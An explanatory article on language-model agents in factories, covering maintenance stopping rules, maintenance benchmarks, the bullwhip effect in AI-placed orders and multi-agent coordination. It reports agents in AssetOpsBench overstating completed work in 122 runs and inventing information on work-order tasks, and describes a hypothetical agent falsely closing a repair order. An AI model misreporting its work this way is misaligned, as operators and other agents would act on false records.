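The last row assumes that a technician can check the running machine for $500 and is always right. Real inspections are less reliable, but the gap is wide enough that the first response to an ambiguous alarm should usually be a cheap check.

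A better detector can also change whether it is worth stopping the machine. *RESCUE* (2026), a paper on robots that stop and start again when a monitor predicts failure, calculates the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still worthwhile. For the lathe, that rate is about 8.2% if a stop costs $2,000 and 3.6% if it costs $4,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3% would therefore justify the $4,000 stop.

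A higher failure rate would also increase the share of alarms that are real. If 20 days in 1,000 came before a failure, 27% of alarms would be real. Failure rates can vary with the season. In Zhou and Patel's records for one chiller in 2017, corrective repairs clustered in the summer. An agent that uses a yearly average failure rate would be too slow to stop such a machine in July and too quick to stop it in January.

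The rule assumes that the stop prevents the failure. In an exercise in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, maintenance lowers a machine's chance of failing during the week from 70% to 40%. A week without a failure earns $100, and maintenance costs $20. Over that week alone, maintenance saves an expected $30 (30% of $100), so it is worth doing. If it cost $40, it would not be worth doing, but the rule would still recommend it because 70% is above 40/100. For the lathe, the $2,000 stop is worthwhile only if the repair prevents at least 65% of the failures that would otherwise occur. Wrong diagnoses can easily bring the share below 65%, since replacing a good bearing does not fix a cracked gear.

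The calculation also assumes that each day's alarm is independent, but a loose sensor may raise the same false alarm every morning until someone tightens it. It treats the two costs as known, but the cost of a stop depends on what the rest of the plant is doing. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent at a warehouse loading dock that must check this before it shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup. The agent confirms either that the remaining robots can handle the flow of packages or that the robot's errors make running it worse than stopping it. Finally, the rule leaves out injuries. If a failure could hurt someone, engineers have to set the limit on safety grounds, whatever a stop costs.

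Language models do not always follow such a rule, even when they have all the numbers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on decisions from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. They asked each model for the probability of an event, then gave it the costs of acting wrongly and of failing to act. The models made choices that contradicted their stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when given the costs, although the evidence was the same. Further training made them much more consistent. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that larger models do better, but a plant can avoid the problem by using ordinary code to make the comparison.

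Yamin and colleagues instead define the threshold as the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of failing to act. The two versions agree if the cost of failing to act is the *extra* cost of a breakdown over a planned stop. For the lathe, that is $18,000, and 2,000 / (2,000 + 18,000) is again 10%. Using the full $20,000 cost of a breakdown would wrongly give 9.1%. The error grows with the cost of the stop. If a stop cost $10,000, the threshold would be 33% instead of 50%.

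### How well language-model agents do maintenance work

Language-model agents have improved at these tasks, though their results vary widely with the equipment and the tools. In *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested them on 99 tasks that maintenance specialists wrote for eight kinds of equipment, including bearings, motors, aircraft engines and batteries. The agents could use 39 tools that run published algorithms, for instance to predict remaining life or compare the costs of planned and unplanned repairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order. Without the specialist tools, Opus 4.6 completed 25% of the tasks.

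The *PHMForge* results also show why the four tasks need separate tests. On a subset of 25 tasks, the model Mistral Medium solved all five on costs and safety but none of the five on remaining life, because it cut off long lists of numbers when passing them to a tool. Opus 4.6 identified bearing faults with 87.2% accuracy, close to the 91.3% of an established method, but was further behind on motors, at 71.4% against 83.6%. When Li and colleagues moved an agent from bearing diagnosis to motor diagnosis without preparation, its completion rate fell to 42.7%, compared with 84.1% on familiar tasks. Testing an agent on a plant's bearings therefore shows little about how the agent will perform on its motors. Both Claude models failed both battery tasks on costs, which were vaguely worded and gave no budget figures. The stopping rule cannot be applied without the costs, so an agent that lacks them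 should ask for them.

Li and colleagues compare the scores with about 85% accuracy, which they say is usually required in industry studies before an agent works unsupervised. A single accuracy threshold is a poor guide to maintenance decisions. An agent that is right 85% of the time may be very useful if its errors are needless $500 inspections, but ruinous if they are missed breakdowns.

Many other results come from AssetOpsBench, which has grown from 141 test scenarios to 467. Its official leaderboard covers seven older models, and IBM lists it as due for revision with the latest ones. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports a 100% pass rate on all 467 scenarios. Those answers came from code that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had written in advance for each family of questions, not from a language model, so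 the result measures their programming and the coverage of their database. For 88 scenarios whose equipment was missing from the database, they also had a language model fill in the missing facts. A second model, acting as judge, passed 81.8% of the resulting answers.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) originally contained 141 scenarios, which IBM's researchers developed with reliability engineers over 18 months. The scenarios are based on four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 descriptions of how equipment fails, and 4,200 work orders from 11 years. In one scenario, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the chiller had been switched off beforehand and its power readings are all zero. The agent should respond that the data do not allow a forecast.

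Patel and colleagues organised four specialist agents, which handle sensor data, failure types, forecasting and work orders, in two ways. In the first, a supervising agent calls one specialist at a time and reads its answer before choosing the next step. In the second, a planner sets out all the steps at the start, and the specialists carry them out. GPT-4.1 completed 65% of tasks under a supervisor, the highest rate of any model, but only 38% with a fixed plan, where the best model completed 46%. A likely reason is that a fixed plan adapts badly to surprises, such as a chiller that turns out to be off.

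Work-order tasks were especially hard for the smaller models. Granite 3.3 8B completed 2 of the 36 and Llama 3.3 70B completed 7, although both completed most of the tasks on sensors, failure types and forecasting. Work-order tasks require an agent to combine years of records over many steps, while a sensor question may need only one lookup.

A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the runs for completion, data retrieval and checking of results. Patel and colleagues chose it because its judgments matched those of four experts on 40 tasks more closely than GPT-4.1's did. Its agreement with the experts on task completion was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own runs. In *PHMForge*, a different model judge agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other, and Li and colleagues relied on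 human scoring rules instead.

Patel and colleagues also ran an automated analysis of 881 runs and found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. The paper gives this as 23.8%, which must be a share of the roughly 510 newly identified problems, since 122 is about 14% of the runs. In about a tenth of cases, an agent failed to ask for clarification when it needed to. Letting the specialist agents ask the supervising agent questions raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%. The questions went to another agent, not a person, so the gain came from information the system already had.

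Better access to data may help too. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru stored the AssetOpsBench records as a knowledge graph, a database that links items such as machines, sensors and failure types. The language model only had to write a query, and the database did the counting and matching. On 139 of the original scenarios, GPT-4's pass rate rose from 65% to 82%, and GPT-4o passed 32 of the 36 work-order tasks. But the two pass rates come from different scoring methods, and comparing them overstates the gain. Under IBM's scoring criteria, though with another judge, GPT-4.1 reached 71% with the graph, against 65% in the original test. Its data-retrieval score was lower, at 51% against 77%. So the improvement is probably closer to 6 percentage points than 17. The results also come from the company that develops the database.

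A high score on known scenarios may not carry over to new ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares public scores with scores on hidden scenarios in a competition with 149 registered teams. There was no significant correlation between the two among the 13 teams with results in the execution track, though 13 teams are too few to rule one out. The public leader dropped from 73% to 45% on the hidden scenarios, while two teams with public scores of 45% rose to 64%. Work orders were again the weak point. The three hardest scenarios in each phase were all work-order tasks, and agents invented information in more than 73% of the attempts at them.

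*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 extensions of AssetOpsBench and found no data linking any of these scores to results in working plants, such as fewer incidents or false alarms. Most of the evidence also comes from one group. Dhaval Patel of IBM co-wrote this review, the competition analysis, *PHMForge* and the original AssetOpsBench paper.

### False completions and prevented failures

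The 122 overstated completions were in data tasks, where nobody was waiting for a repair. In a plant, a false claim of completion would affect later decisions about the machine. Suppose an agent closes the work order for lathe 4 although the technician never fitted the new bearing. The agent now assumes a daily chance of failure of 1 in 1,000, as for a new bearing, instead of 1 in 100. When the alarm sounds again on Monday, the agent calculates a 1.8% chance that the alarm is real. This is below the 10% threshold, so the lathe keeps running on the worn bearing.

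If a maintenance agent falsely records that a lathe's bearing was replaced, other agents will act on that record. The scheduling agent may give the lathe its most urgent jobs, and the supply agent may order another bearing although the spare is still on the shelf. When the old bearing breaks, the history will show a new bearing that failed within days, which distorts the life estimates for similar machines. A silent fault, in which equipment reports success although nothing physical happened, can do the same damage even if the agent reports honestly. The plant should therefore close a work order only on evidence that the agent cannot produce itself, such as a vibration reading after restart, a stores record showing that the bearing left the shelf, or the technician's confirmation.

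If a technician replaces a bearing and the lathe then runs well, nobody knows whether the old bearing would have failed within days or lasted another year. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) counts a preventive replacement as justified only if the light would otherwise have failed before the next visit. A simulation can calculate whether that would have happened, but a plant cannot observe it.

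The missing evidence can mislead an agent that learns from the plant's records. If the plant stops on every alarm during the 1,000 machine-days, and repairs prevent all nine failures that the detector correctly warned of, the only failure on record is the one it missed. A model trained naively on this history would learn to ignore the detector, because no alarm was followed by a failure and the only failure came without an alarm. The breakdowns would then return. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a paper on fault diagnosis, notes that labelled examples of faults are often scarce, and good maintenance makes them even scarcer.

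Part of the remedy is to record each repair as an interrupted observation, meaning that the bearing lasted *at least* until Saturday but its full life is unknown. Statistical methods for estimating lifetimes can use these incomplete records. A technician can also cut open the old bearing and measure the wear, which will at least reveal a false alarm if the bearing is sound. The most direct evidence comes from deliberately ignoring a few alarms. If a stop costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $20,000, each ignored alarm costs the plant about $1,100 on average. That may be worth paying to learn how good the detector is, provided that a breakdown would endanger nobody.

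## How a demand spike spreads through orders and stock

Unlike a maintenance agent, which mostly affects its own plant, a supply agent affects other companies because its purchases become their demand. When orders jump, the supply agent has to decide how much extra material to buy before anyone can know whether the jump will last. If each company in the chain buys a little more than it sells, a small rise in customer demand can become a very large rise in orders to the furthest supplier.

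### Lead time, inventory position and the order-up-to policy

Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. A backlog is the quantity of goods that a company still owes its customers. To decide what to buy, an agent needs the inventory position, which is the stock on hand plus the goods on order minus the backlog. A pump dealer with 30 pumps on the shelf, 90 on order and 20 owed to customers has an inventory position of 100.

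Under an order-up-to policy, the buyer orders enough each week to bring its inventory position up to a target. Suppose the dealer expects to sell 100 pumps a week and wants to cover two weeks, so its target is 200. After it sells 100, its position falls to 100, so it orders 100 more. As long as the target stays fixed, the dealer's orders match its sales.

Now suppose the dealer forecasts demand as the average of the last five weeks' sales, and it sells 150 pumps one week. Its position falls to 50. The forecast rises to 110 and the target to 220, so the dealer orders 170 pumps. Of these, 150 replace the pumps it sold and 20 raise its position to the new target.

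The pump plant, which usually receives an order for 100, now receives one for 170. If it uses the same policy, it orders 198 castings, and the foundry that makes them orders metal for about 237. In week 6 the spike drops out of the dealer's average, the target returns to 200, and the dealer orders only 80:

| | Usual week | Week 1 (spike) | Weeks 2–5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
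| Dealer orders | 100 | 170 | 100 | 80 |
| Pump plant orders | 100 | 198 | 100 | 44 |
| Foundry orders | 100 | 237 | 100 | −18 |

The negative number means the foundry would have to send metal back. If it cannot, it orders nothing in week 6 and 82 in week 7. A smaller spike follows in week 11, when the low orders drop out of the averages and the foundry orders 134. Over the whole episode, each company buys only 50 units more than usual, the same as the customers did. But the metal supplier receives an order more than twice the usual size and then, five weeks later, none.

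### Measuring the bullwhip effect

In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more at each step from customer to retailer to factory to supplier. Procter & Gamble named the effect after studying its Pampers diapers. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that shops sold the diapers at a fairly steady rate, but distributors' orders varied much more, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still.

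The usual measure is a ratio:

bullwhip ratio = variance of the orders a company places / variance of the demand it receives

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio above 1 means that the company amplifies the variation it receives.

For the dealer, the ratio follows from its ordering rule. Each order equals 1.4 times the latest week's demand minus 0.4 times the demand five weeks before that. If demand in different weeks is independent and equally variable, the ratio is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, give the general result for a lead time of L weeks and a forecast that averages p weeks:

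bullwhip ratio ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, this is again 2.12. Doubling the lead time to four weeks raises it to 3.88, while doubling the forecast window to ten weeks lowers it to 1.48. However, a longer window makes the forecast slower to catch up with a lasting rise in demand.

*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, explains the formula's assumptions. The formula gives the exact ratio when the target is a simple multiple of the forecast, as it is for the dealer. If the buyer also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors, the ratio can be higher. Average demand has to stay constant, so the formula covers ordinary variation and temporary spikes but not a lasting jump. It also assumes that buyers can return surplus goods for free. The researchers' simulations suggest that this assumption usually matters little, but the foundry's order of −18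 violates it.

The ratios multiply along a chain. Three companies with a ratio of 2.12 each have a combined ratio of at least 9.5, and the exact figure for this chain is 13.5. If the dealer shared its sales figures and all three companies used them to forecast, the combined ratio would fall to 6.3, and the foundry would order 210 instead of 237 in the week of the spike. Even with shared data, the ratio stays above 1 because each company still adjusts its own target and passes the adjustment on to its supplier.

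### Temporary or lasting?

A five-week average is a compromise between ignoring the jump and treating it as permanent. Suppose the dealer instead assumes at once that sales will stay at 150. Its target becomes 300, and it orders 250 pumps. If the plant and the foundry treat the orders they receive in the same way, the plant orders 550 castings and the foundry orders metal for 1,450. When sales return to 100, the three companies together have 1,300 surplus units in stock or on order, enough for thirteen weeks of sales.

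The opposite mistake is to treat a lasting rise as temporary. If sales stay at 150 pumps a week but the dealer still forecasts 100, its target of 200 no longer covers two weeks of demand, which is now 300. The dealer orders 150 a week, which only replaces what it sells, so it stays 100 pumps short until somebody raises the forecast. If it forecasts with the five-week average instead, the shortage shrinks by 20 pumps a week and is gone after five weeks.

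Whether it is worse to buy too much or too little depends on the goods. Suppose a surplus pump costs the dealer $2 a week to store and a late one costs $10 a week in penalties. Over one week, buying 100 extra pumps for a spike that fades costs $200, while failing to buy them for a rise that lasts costs $1,000. As with the stopping rule for machines, the dealer can compare the two costs, and should buy if the chance that the rise will last is above 200/1,200, or about 17%. But if the pumps are custom-made and the dealer would lose $200 on each unsold one, the threshold is about 95%. A supply agent therefore needs data on whether a surplus could be used or resold, as well as an estimate of how likely the spike is to last.

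### Order batches, discounts and shortages

Updating forecasts is one of four causes of the bullwhip effect that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analyse in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Another is batching, as when a plant that orders once a month sends its supplier a month's demand in one day and then nothing for weeks. Price changes have a similar effect, because buyers stock up during a discount and stop buying when it ends.

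The remaining cause is rationing, which is especially relevant to a demand spike. Suppose two plants each need 100 castings, but the foundry can make only 150 and divides them in proportion to the orders. If both plants order 100, each receives 75. If one orders 200, it receives the 100 it needs and the other gets 50. Both therefore have a reason to order 200, but if both do, each still receives 75, and the foundry has orders for 400 castings when its customers need 200.

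Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When buyers expect rationing and each chooses its best order given what the others do, they order more than they would with unlimited supply. This incentive appears only when supply looks tight, so it adds to the forecasting effect just as demand is rising. Buyers raise their forecasts, expect others to do the same, and order even more in case supply runs short.

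Hewlett-Packard could not meet demand for its LaserJet III printer, so it rationed the printers, and orders surged. Managers could not tell which orders reflected real customers. When the company lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled their orders, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars.

To discourage inflated orders, a supplier can divide scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that a larger order no longer brings a larger share. It can also use a contract that makes inflated orders harder to cancel. Lee and colleagues describe one in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then must buy what it forecast. A spending cap on a purchasing agent would limit the size of an inflated order but would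 not remove the incentive to inflate it.

### The Beer Game

Much of the evidence on how people order comes from the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive deliveries, ship what they can and decide how much to order. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog costs $1. The players try to keep their team's total cost low, but they are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

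*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working-paper version of a study published in 1989, analysed 11 games with 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week until week 5, when they began buying eight. That single change drove factory orders to an average peak of 32 cases, and the variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Sterman had discarded 37 other games, mostly because of bookkeeping errors, so these teams were probably more careful than most.

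The players' main mistake was forgetting goods already on order. Sterman compares it to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not yet arrived. He estimated how much of the goods on order each player took into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and the average was 0.34. Suppose a buyer is 100 pumps short, delivery takes four weeks, and the buyer tries to close the whole gap every week. A buyer who counts everything on order will order 100 extra pumps in total, while a buyer at 0.34 will order 100, then 66, then 44, then 29, or about 238 in total.

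Lee and colleagues offered another explanation. Sterman's players did not know how demand would behave, so they could reasonably treat a rise in orders as a sign of more to come. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by telling 44 students that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and kept this on the board throughout the game. The best policy was then to pass on the orders received. The variance of orders still rose from one company to the next in 82% of cases, and all 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock. Reasonable forecasting therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

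In a second experiment, 44 other students could also see the stock and backlog of everyone in their chain. The variance now rose in 69% of cases. The improvement came mainly from the distributors and factories, which could see shortages building up among their customers. But 42 of the 44 players still made the underlying mistake of giving too little weight to goods on order.

### How language models order

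*AIM-Bench* tests whether language models make similar mistakes. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran five models from 2024 and 2025 in five simulated settings:

- a single order for one selling period, in which leftovers are worthless;
- repeated orders with uncertain demand and delivery times;
- the Beer Game;
- a central warehouse that supplies several smaller ones, which can also buy directly from the manufacturer;
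- a supply network with a normal supplier and a faster, more expensive one.

One of the three biases measured in the single-period setting was anchoring, in which a buyer orders too close to average demand when a different quantity would be more profitable. A score of 0 means the buyer placed the best order, and 1 means the order equaled average demand. If average demand is 100 and the best order is 140, GPT-4.1, which scored 0.405, would order about 124. GPT-4o, which scored 1 in one test, would order 100. DeepSeek-V3, which scored 1.375, would adjust in the wrong direction and order 85. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring.

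The second bias was demand chasing, or moving each order towards the previous period's demand even though that demand has no bearing on what the next order should be. The models did this much less than people do. To test for the third bias, the researchers described the task in terms of either profits or losses. The wording did not reliably change how much risk the models took.

*AIM-Bench* found that all five models amplified demand in the Beer Game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best model on anchoring, had the strongest bullwhip effect, with ratios of 19.2 and 28.6. These are ratios of standard deviations, and squaring the lower one to compare it with the variance ratios above gives about 370. In Croson and Donohue's first experiment, average variance grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 from one company to the next. The gap is very large, although the two games were not identical.

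The models' rankings also changed with the setting. GPT-4.1 had the lowest costs with repeated orders and in both supply networks, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o beat it in the Beer Game. A plant choosing a purchasing model should therefore test it on a supply chain like its own.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues tried two remedies. Prompting Qwen 2.5 to reason more slowly and deliberately cut its anchoring score from 0.70 to 0.255. Giving the agents information about their partners lowered the same model's bullwhip ratio in the Beer Game from 13.8 to 4.5 (about 190 to 20 when measured as variance). GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but only because it began to copy its partners' orders. Tests also need to measure costs and shortages, because a low bullwhip ratio is no use if orders stop responding to demand.

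The instructions an agent receives can matter even more than the information. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, ran the Beer Game with Croson and Donohue's demand pattern and gave the agents different attitudes to risk. In some runs, each agent could also see its supplier's stock, backlog and lead time. The table shows the variance amplification at the factory:

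| Agents' attitude | No shared information | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid running out | 54,216 | 378 |
| Balance both costs | 109 | 6.3 |
| Keep stock low and accept shortages | 246 | 112 |

The largest figure implies that the factory's weekly orders varied by several hundred cases, although customers bought about four a week and the factory could make only 20. An instruction such as "never run out" can be dangerous when every company in a chain follows it. Shared information helped at the factory in all three instances, but it made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders more variable among the agents that accepted shortages.

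*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested whether language models behave like the people in published experiments. It repeated Croson and Donohue's comparison with 11 models, none using extended reasoning. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the finding that sharing stock information reduces swings in orders. The test required a p-value below 0.01, which the original human result of 0.028 would not have met, so some of the other models may have shown a weak effect that the test missed. In some supply chains, agents near the factory destabilised orders even when those near the customer used the information well.

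The same paper repeated an experiment on temporary and lasting changes in demand. It measured how much of each surprise people or models carried into their next forecast. Applied to a jump of 50 pumps, the results would raise the forecast by these amounts:

| Forecaster | Changes are temporary | Changes mostly last |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 47 |
| People | 30 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 35 |
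| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 13 |

The models were better than people at ignoring temporary changes and worse at following lasting ones. The huge swings in the Beer Game more likely come from how the agents handle shortages and goods on order, because such cautious forecasts would not cause them on their own. A plant might therefore let a model help with the forecast but set the order quantity with a formula based on inventory position.

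All of these models are old, so the results are a poor guide to how well the leading models of late 2026 would place orders. The results also don't cover agent bullwhip, which is the growth of differences between repeated runs. A 2026 Beer Game study of autonomous agents examined that effect.

### Would similar agents over-order together?

If many companies used similar models to do their purchasing, the models might react to a shortage in the same way. Suppose 20 plants buy the same part, and each plant's order typically differs from its real need by 10 units. The total is typically off by about 45 units if the errors are independent, because many cancel out, but by 200 if all 20 plants make the same error.

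For this to happen, copies of a model would first have to order more alike than human buyers do. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao provide some indirect support for this, finding that models often reproduce the average human tendency but not the spread of human answers. Similarity between *different* models is more doubtful. In *AIM-Bench*, Qwen 2.5 held far too much stock in the repeated-order setting while DeepSeek-V3 ran out more than half the time, so some of their errors would cancel in a market split between the two.

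The agents would also have to inflate their orders when they expect rationing. In theory, rational buyers will do so, and human buyers have done so repeatedly. The Beer Game cannot show whether language models would, because each supplier in it has only one customer, so buyers don't compete for stock. A suitable test would have many buyers and one supplier that divides limited stock in proportion to their orders. Comparing buyers that all use the same model with buyers that use different models, and with people, would show how much sharing a model adds to order inflation.

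Finally, the orders would have to reach the same suppliers at about the same time. Much simpler software has already caused this. Many assembly plants use material requirements planning software, which calculates the parts a production plan needs and issues the purchase orders. Lee and colleagues report that most plants with a monthly planning cycle ran it at almost the same time, and that some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. According to their model, if 20 customers all order on the same day rather than on independently chosen days, the variance due to timing is 20 times as large. The software can bunch orders in this way even when it calculates every plant's needs correctly. The hypothesis about language models also requires the order quantities to be too high.

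Even if all these conditions hold, shared models would add to a problem that exists without them. In the 1980s, computer makers who feared a shortage of memory chips placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the rest. Suppliers that ration stock based on past sales weaken the incentive to inflate orders, whether people or agents place them. Staggering the agents' ordering days would also address the bunching of orders.

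## Coordinating the scheduling, maintenance and supply agents

When a machine fails during a demand spike, the plant has to decide at the same time which jobs to move, how thoroughly to repair the machine and what to buy. Coordination means making these decisions so that the plant can carry them out together and the result is good for the plant as a whole. Agents can exchange messages and still make plans that conflict. Suppose lathe 4 has broken down. The maintenance agent announces a repair on Tuesday morning, the supply agent announces that the bearing for the repair will arrive on Wednesday, and the scheduling agent announces an urgent job on the lathe for Tuesday afternoon. Some of the agents then have to change their plans, for instance by moving the repair to Wednesday and the job to another lathe.

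### Conflicting targets

Plans that fit together can still be poor if each agent pursues its own target. Suppose the pump plant has orders for 800 pumps this week instead of the usual 500. Every casting passes through one lathe, which turns 20 an hour for 40 hours a week, just enough to fill the orders. On Monday morning its spindle fails. A technician can patch it in 2 hours, after which the lathe runs at 70% of its normal speed, or repair it fully in 10 hours. The plant would make 38 × 14 = 532 pumps by the end of the week with the patch and 30 × 20 = 600 with the full repair.

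The plant judges the maintenance agent by repair time, so the agent chooses the patch. It judges the supply agent by stock cost, so that agent cuts the week's delivery to 532 castings, the most a patched lathe can use. It judges the scheduling agent by throughput, which would be highest with a full repair and 600 castings. Suppose each extra pump is worth $25, a surplus casting costs $2 to hold for the week, and the full repair costs $1,000 more than the patch. Compared with a patch and 532 castings, the plant gains or loses these amounts:

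| | 532 castings | 600 castings |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | $0 | −$136 |
| Full repair | −$1,000 | +$700 |

The plant gains only if the maintenance and supply agents both change their decisions. If only the maintenance agent does, the lathe runs out of castings and the plant has paid for a better repair without making more pumps. If only the supply agent does, 68 castings sit unused. The scheduling agent's target favours the best plan here, but it would favour the same plan even if the full repair cost $2,000 more than the patch, and the plant would then lose $300.

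The result also depends on how far ahead the agents look. The patched lathe stays ahead in total output for about the first 29 working hours. If the plant judged the scheduling agent by Monday's output, that agent would therefore agree with the maintenance agent.

Ren and colleagues list conflicts between agents with different objectives and data among the main obstacles to using agents in industry. To resolve them, a plant needs a way to compare complete plans and a common measure, such as total cost, which it can also use to train the agents. How the agents are arranged determines who compares the plans.

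### Bidding for tasks

The oldest arrangement discussed here works like a call for tenders. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers and demonstrated it on simulated sensors that tracked road traffic. In a factory, it would handle a broken lathe with jobs waiting as follows:

1. The lathe's agent announces each job, with the requirements a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
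2. Agents for idle machines that meet the requirements rank the announcements and bid, for instance by stating when they could finish.
3. The lathe's agent awards each job to the best bidder.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result. If the winner also breaks down, the lathe's agent announces the job again.

No agent is permanently in charge, and a winner can announce parts of its own job to others. But bids can interfere with each other. Suppose two jobs are waiting at 8:00, and each would take three hours on lathe 5 or four on lathe 6. Lathe 5 bids to finish each job by 11:00 and wins both, so the second job ends at 14:00. Lathe 6 would have finished it at 12:00. Smith considered letting bidders refuse an award, which takes extra messages, and allowing each bidder only one open bid at a time, which leaves machines idle while they wait for an answer.

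Smith concluded that the protocol suits problems that split into fairly independent tasks. The repair and the casting order in the pump example are not independent, so auctioning them separately would miss the $700 gain. In *A Negotiation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach*, the machines that bid for jobs after a breakdown are all trained on a shared reward, which reduces this weakness. According to *Coordinating from Memory* (2026), a paper on reusing experience from earlier disruptions, bidding under fixed rules adapts less well to machine failures and urgent jobs.

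Bussmann and Schild's *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* describes a system at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler in which each workpiece auctioned its next operation to the machines. The choice of machine took into account how much work the machine already had and whether finished parts could leave it. A machine with a blocked exit eventually stopped accepting work, which in turn blocked the machines that fed it. This signalled the bottleneck to machines further up the line without a central planner.

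Holonic manufacturing keeps some of this independence but adds a loose hierarchy. The writer Arthur Koestler coined "holon" for something that is both a whole and part of a larger whole. Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), in *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, trace the approach to disappointing attempts in the 1980s to link automated workstations into fully automated factories. *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (1998) presents their group's design, PROSA, which has agents for orders, product types and resources such as machines, with optional staff agents that give advice.

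An order's agent queries the product's agent for the operations that can come next. It then sends out small programs that simulate possible routes, checking with each machine's agent when it could finish. The order's agent picks a route and reserves time on the machines, renewing the reservations regularly so they don't lapse. It also keeps looking for better routes, so when a machine fails and its predicted finish times get later, orders headed there switch to other routes. Early versions of PROSA did not explore routes in advance and made short-sighted decisions.

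Van Brussel and Valckenaers show the value of reservations using two robotic wheelchairs that had to pass through the same narrow corridor in opposite directions. Without coordination, both entered at almost the same time and got stuck. When the corridor had its own agent to assign time slots, one wheelchair waited outside for the other.

*CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) describes a version of bidding that limits how many agents take part. An agent that loses a machine first asks a few suitable neighbours for offers. It treats the offers as tentative until it has checked that the new plan meets the need and that it does not change the old plan too much or carry too much risk. If the plan fails either check, the agent asks a wider circle. In a simulated plant with 20 machines and 6 mobile robots, this took less time and fewer messages than replanning centrally. However, the original schedule used only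 about half the plant's capacity, so nearby agents probably had capacity to help, which they would not have during a demand spike. Bi also notes that the tests did not include bidding within a fixed circle, so the benefit may not come from widening it.

### An orchestrator, peers or a single agent

Köhle and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, compared three other arrangements in their simulated factory, which puts wooden blocks on plates. A six-sided conveyor connects a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, and modules for inspection, recycling and delivery.

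When an orchestrator directs production, the conveyor's agent takes that role. It decides which module a plate should go to next, moves it there and sends a command to that module's agent. The module's agent does the work and replies, and the conveyor's agent then chooses the next step.

In the peer-to-peer arrangement, no single agent directs production. The plate dispenser's agent starts an order. Each module's agent then does its part, moves the plate on and sends a message to the next module's agent. An agent has information only about its own part of the order and can send messages only to certain other agents.

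The single agent can control every module and has instructions for the whole process. It acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, so it does not need to message other agents.

In all three arrangements, separate software tracked the state of the factory and gave it to the language model before each step. It also hid any action that was physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that was not in the inspection module. The model was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, running on one workstation. Each arrangement attempted nine challenges ten times:

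| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: Single orders, including one refill and one defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: Every block in one assembly module is defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8: Assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9: Conveyor reports success but the plate does not move | 100% | 50% | 40% |
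| Mean solve rate | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Mean time | 279 s | 353 s | 163 s |

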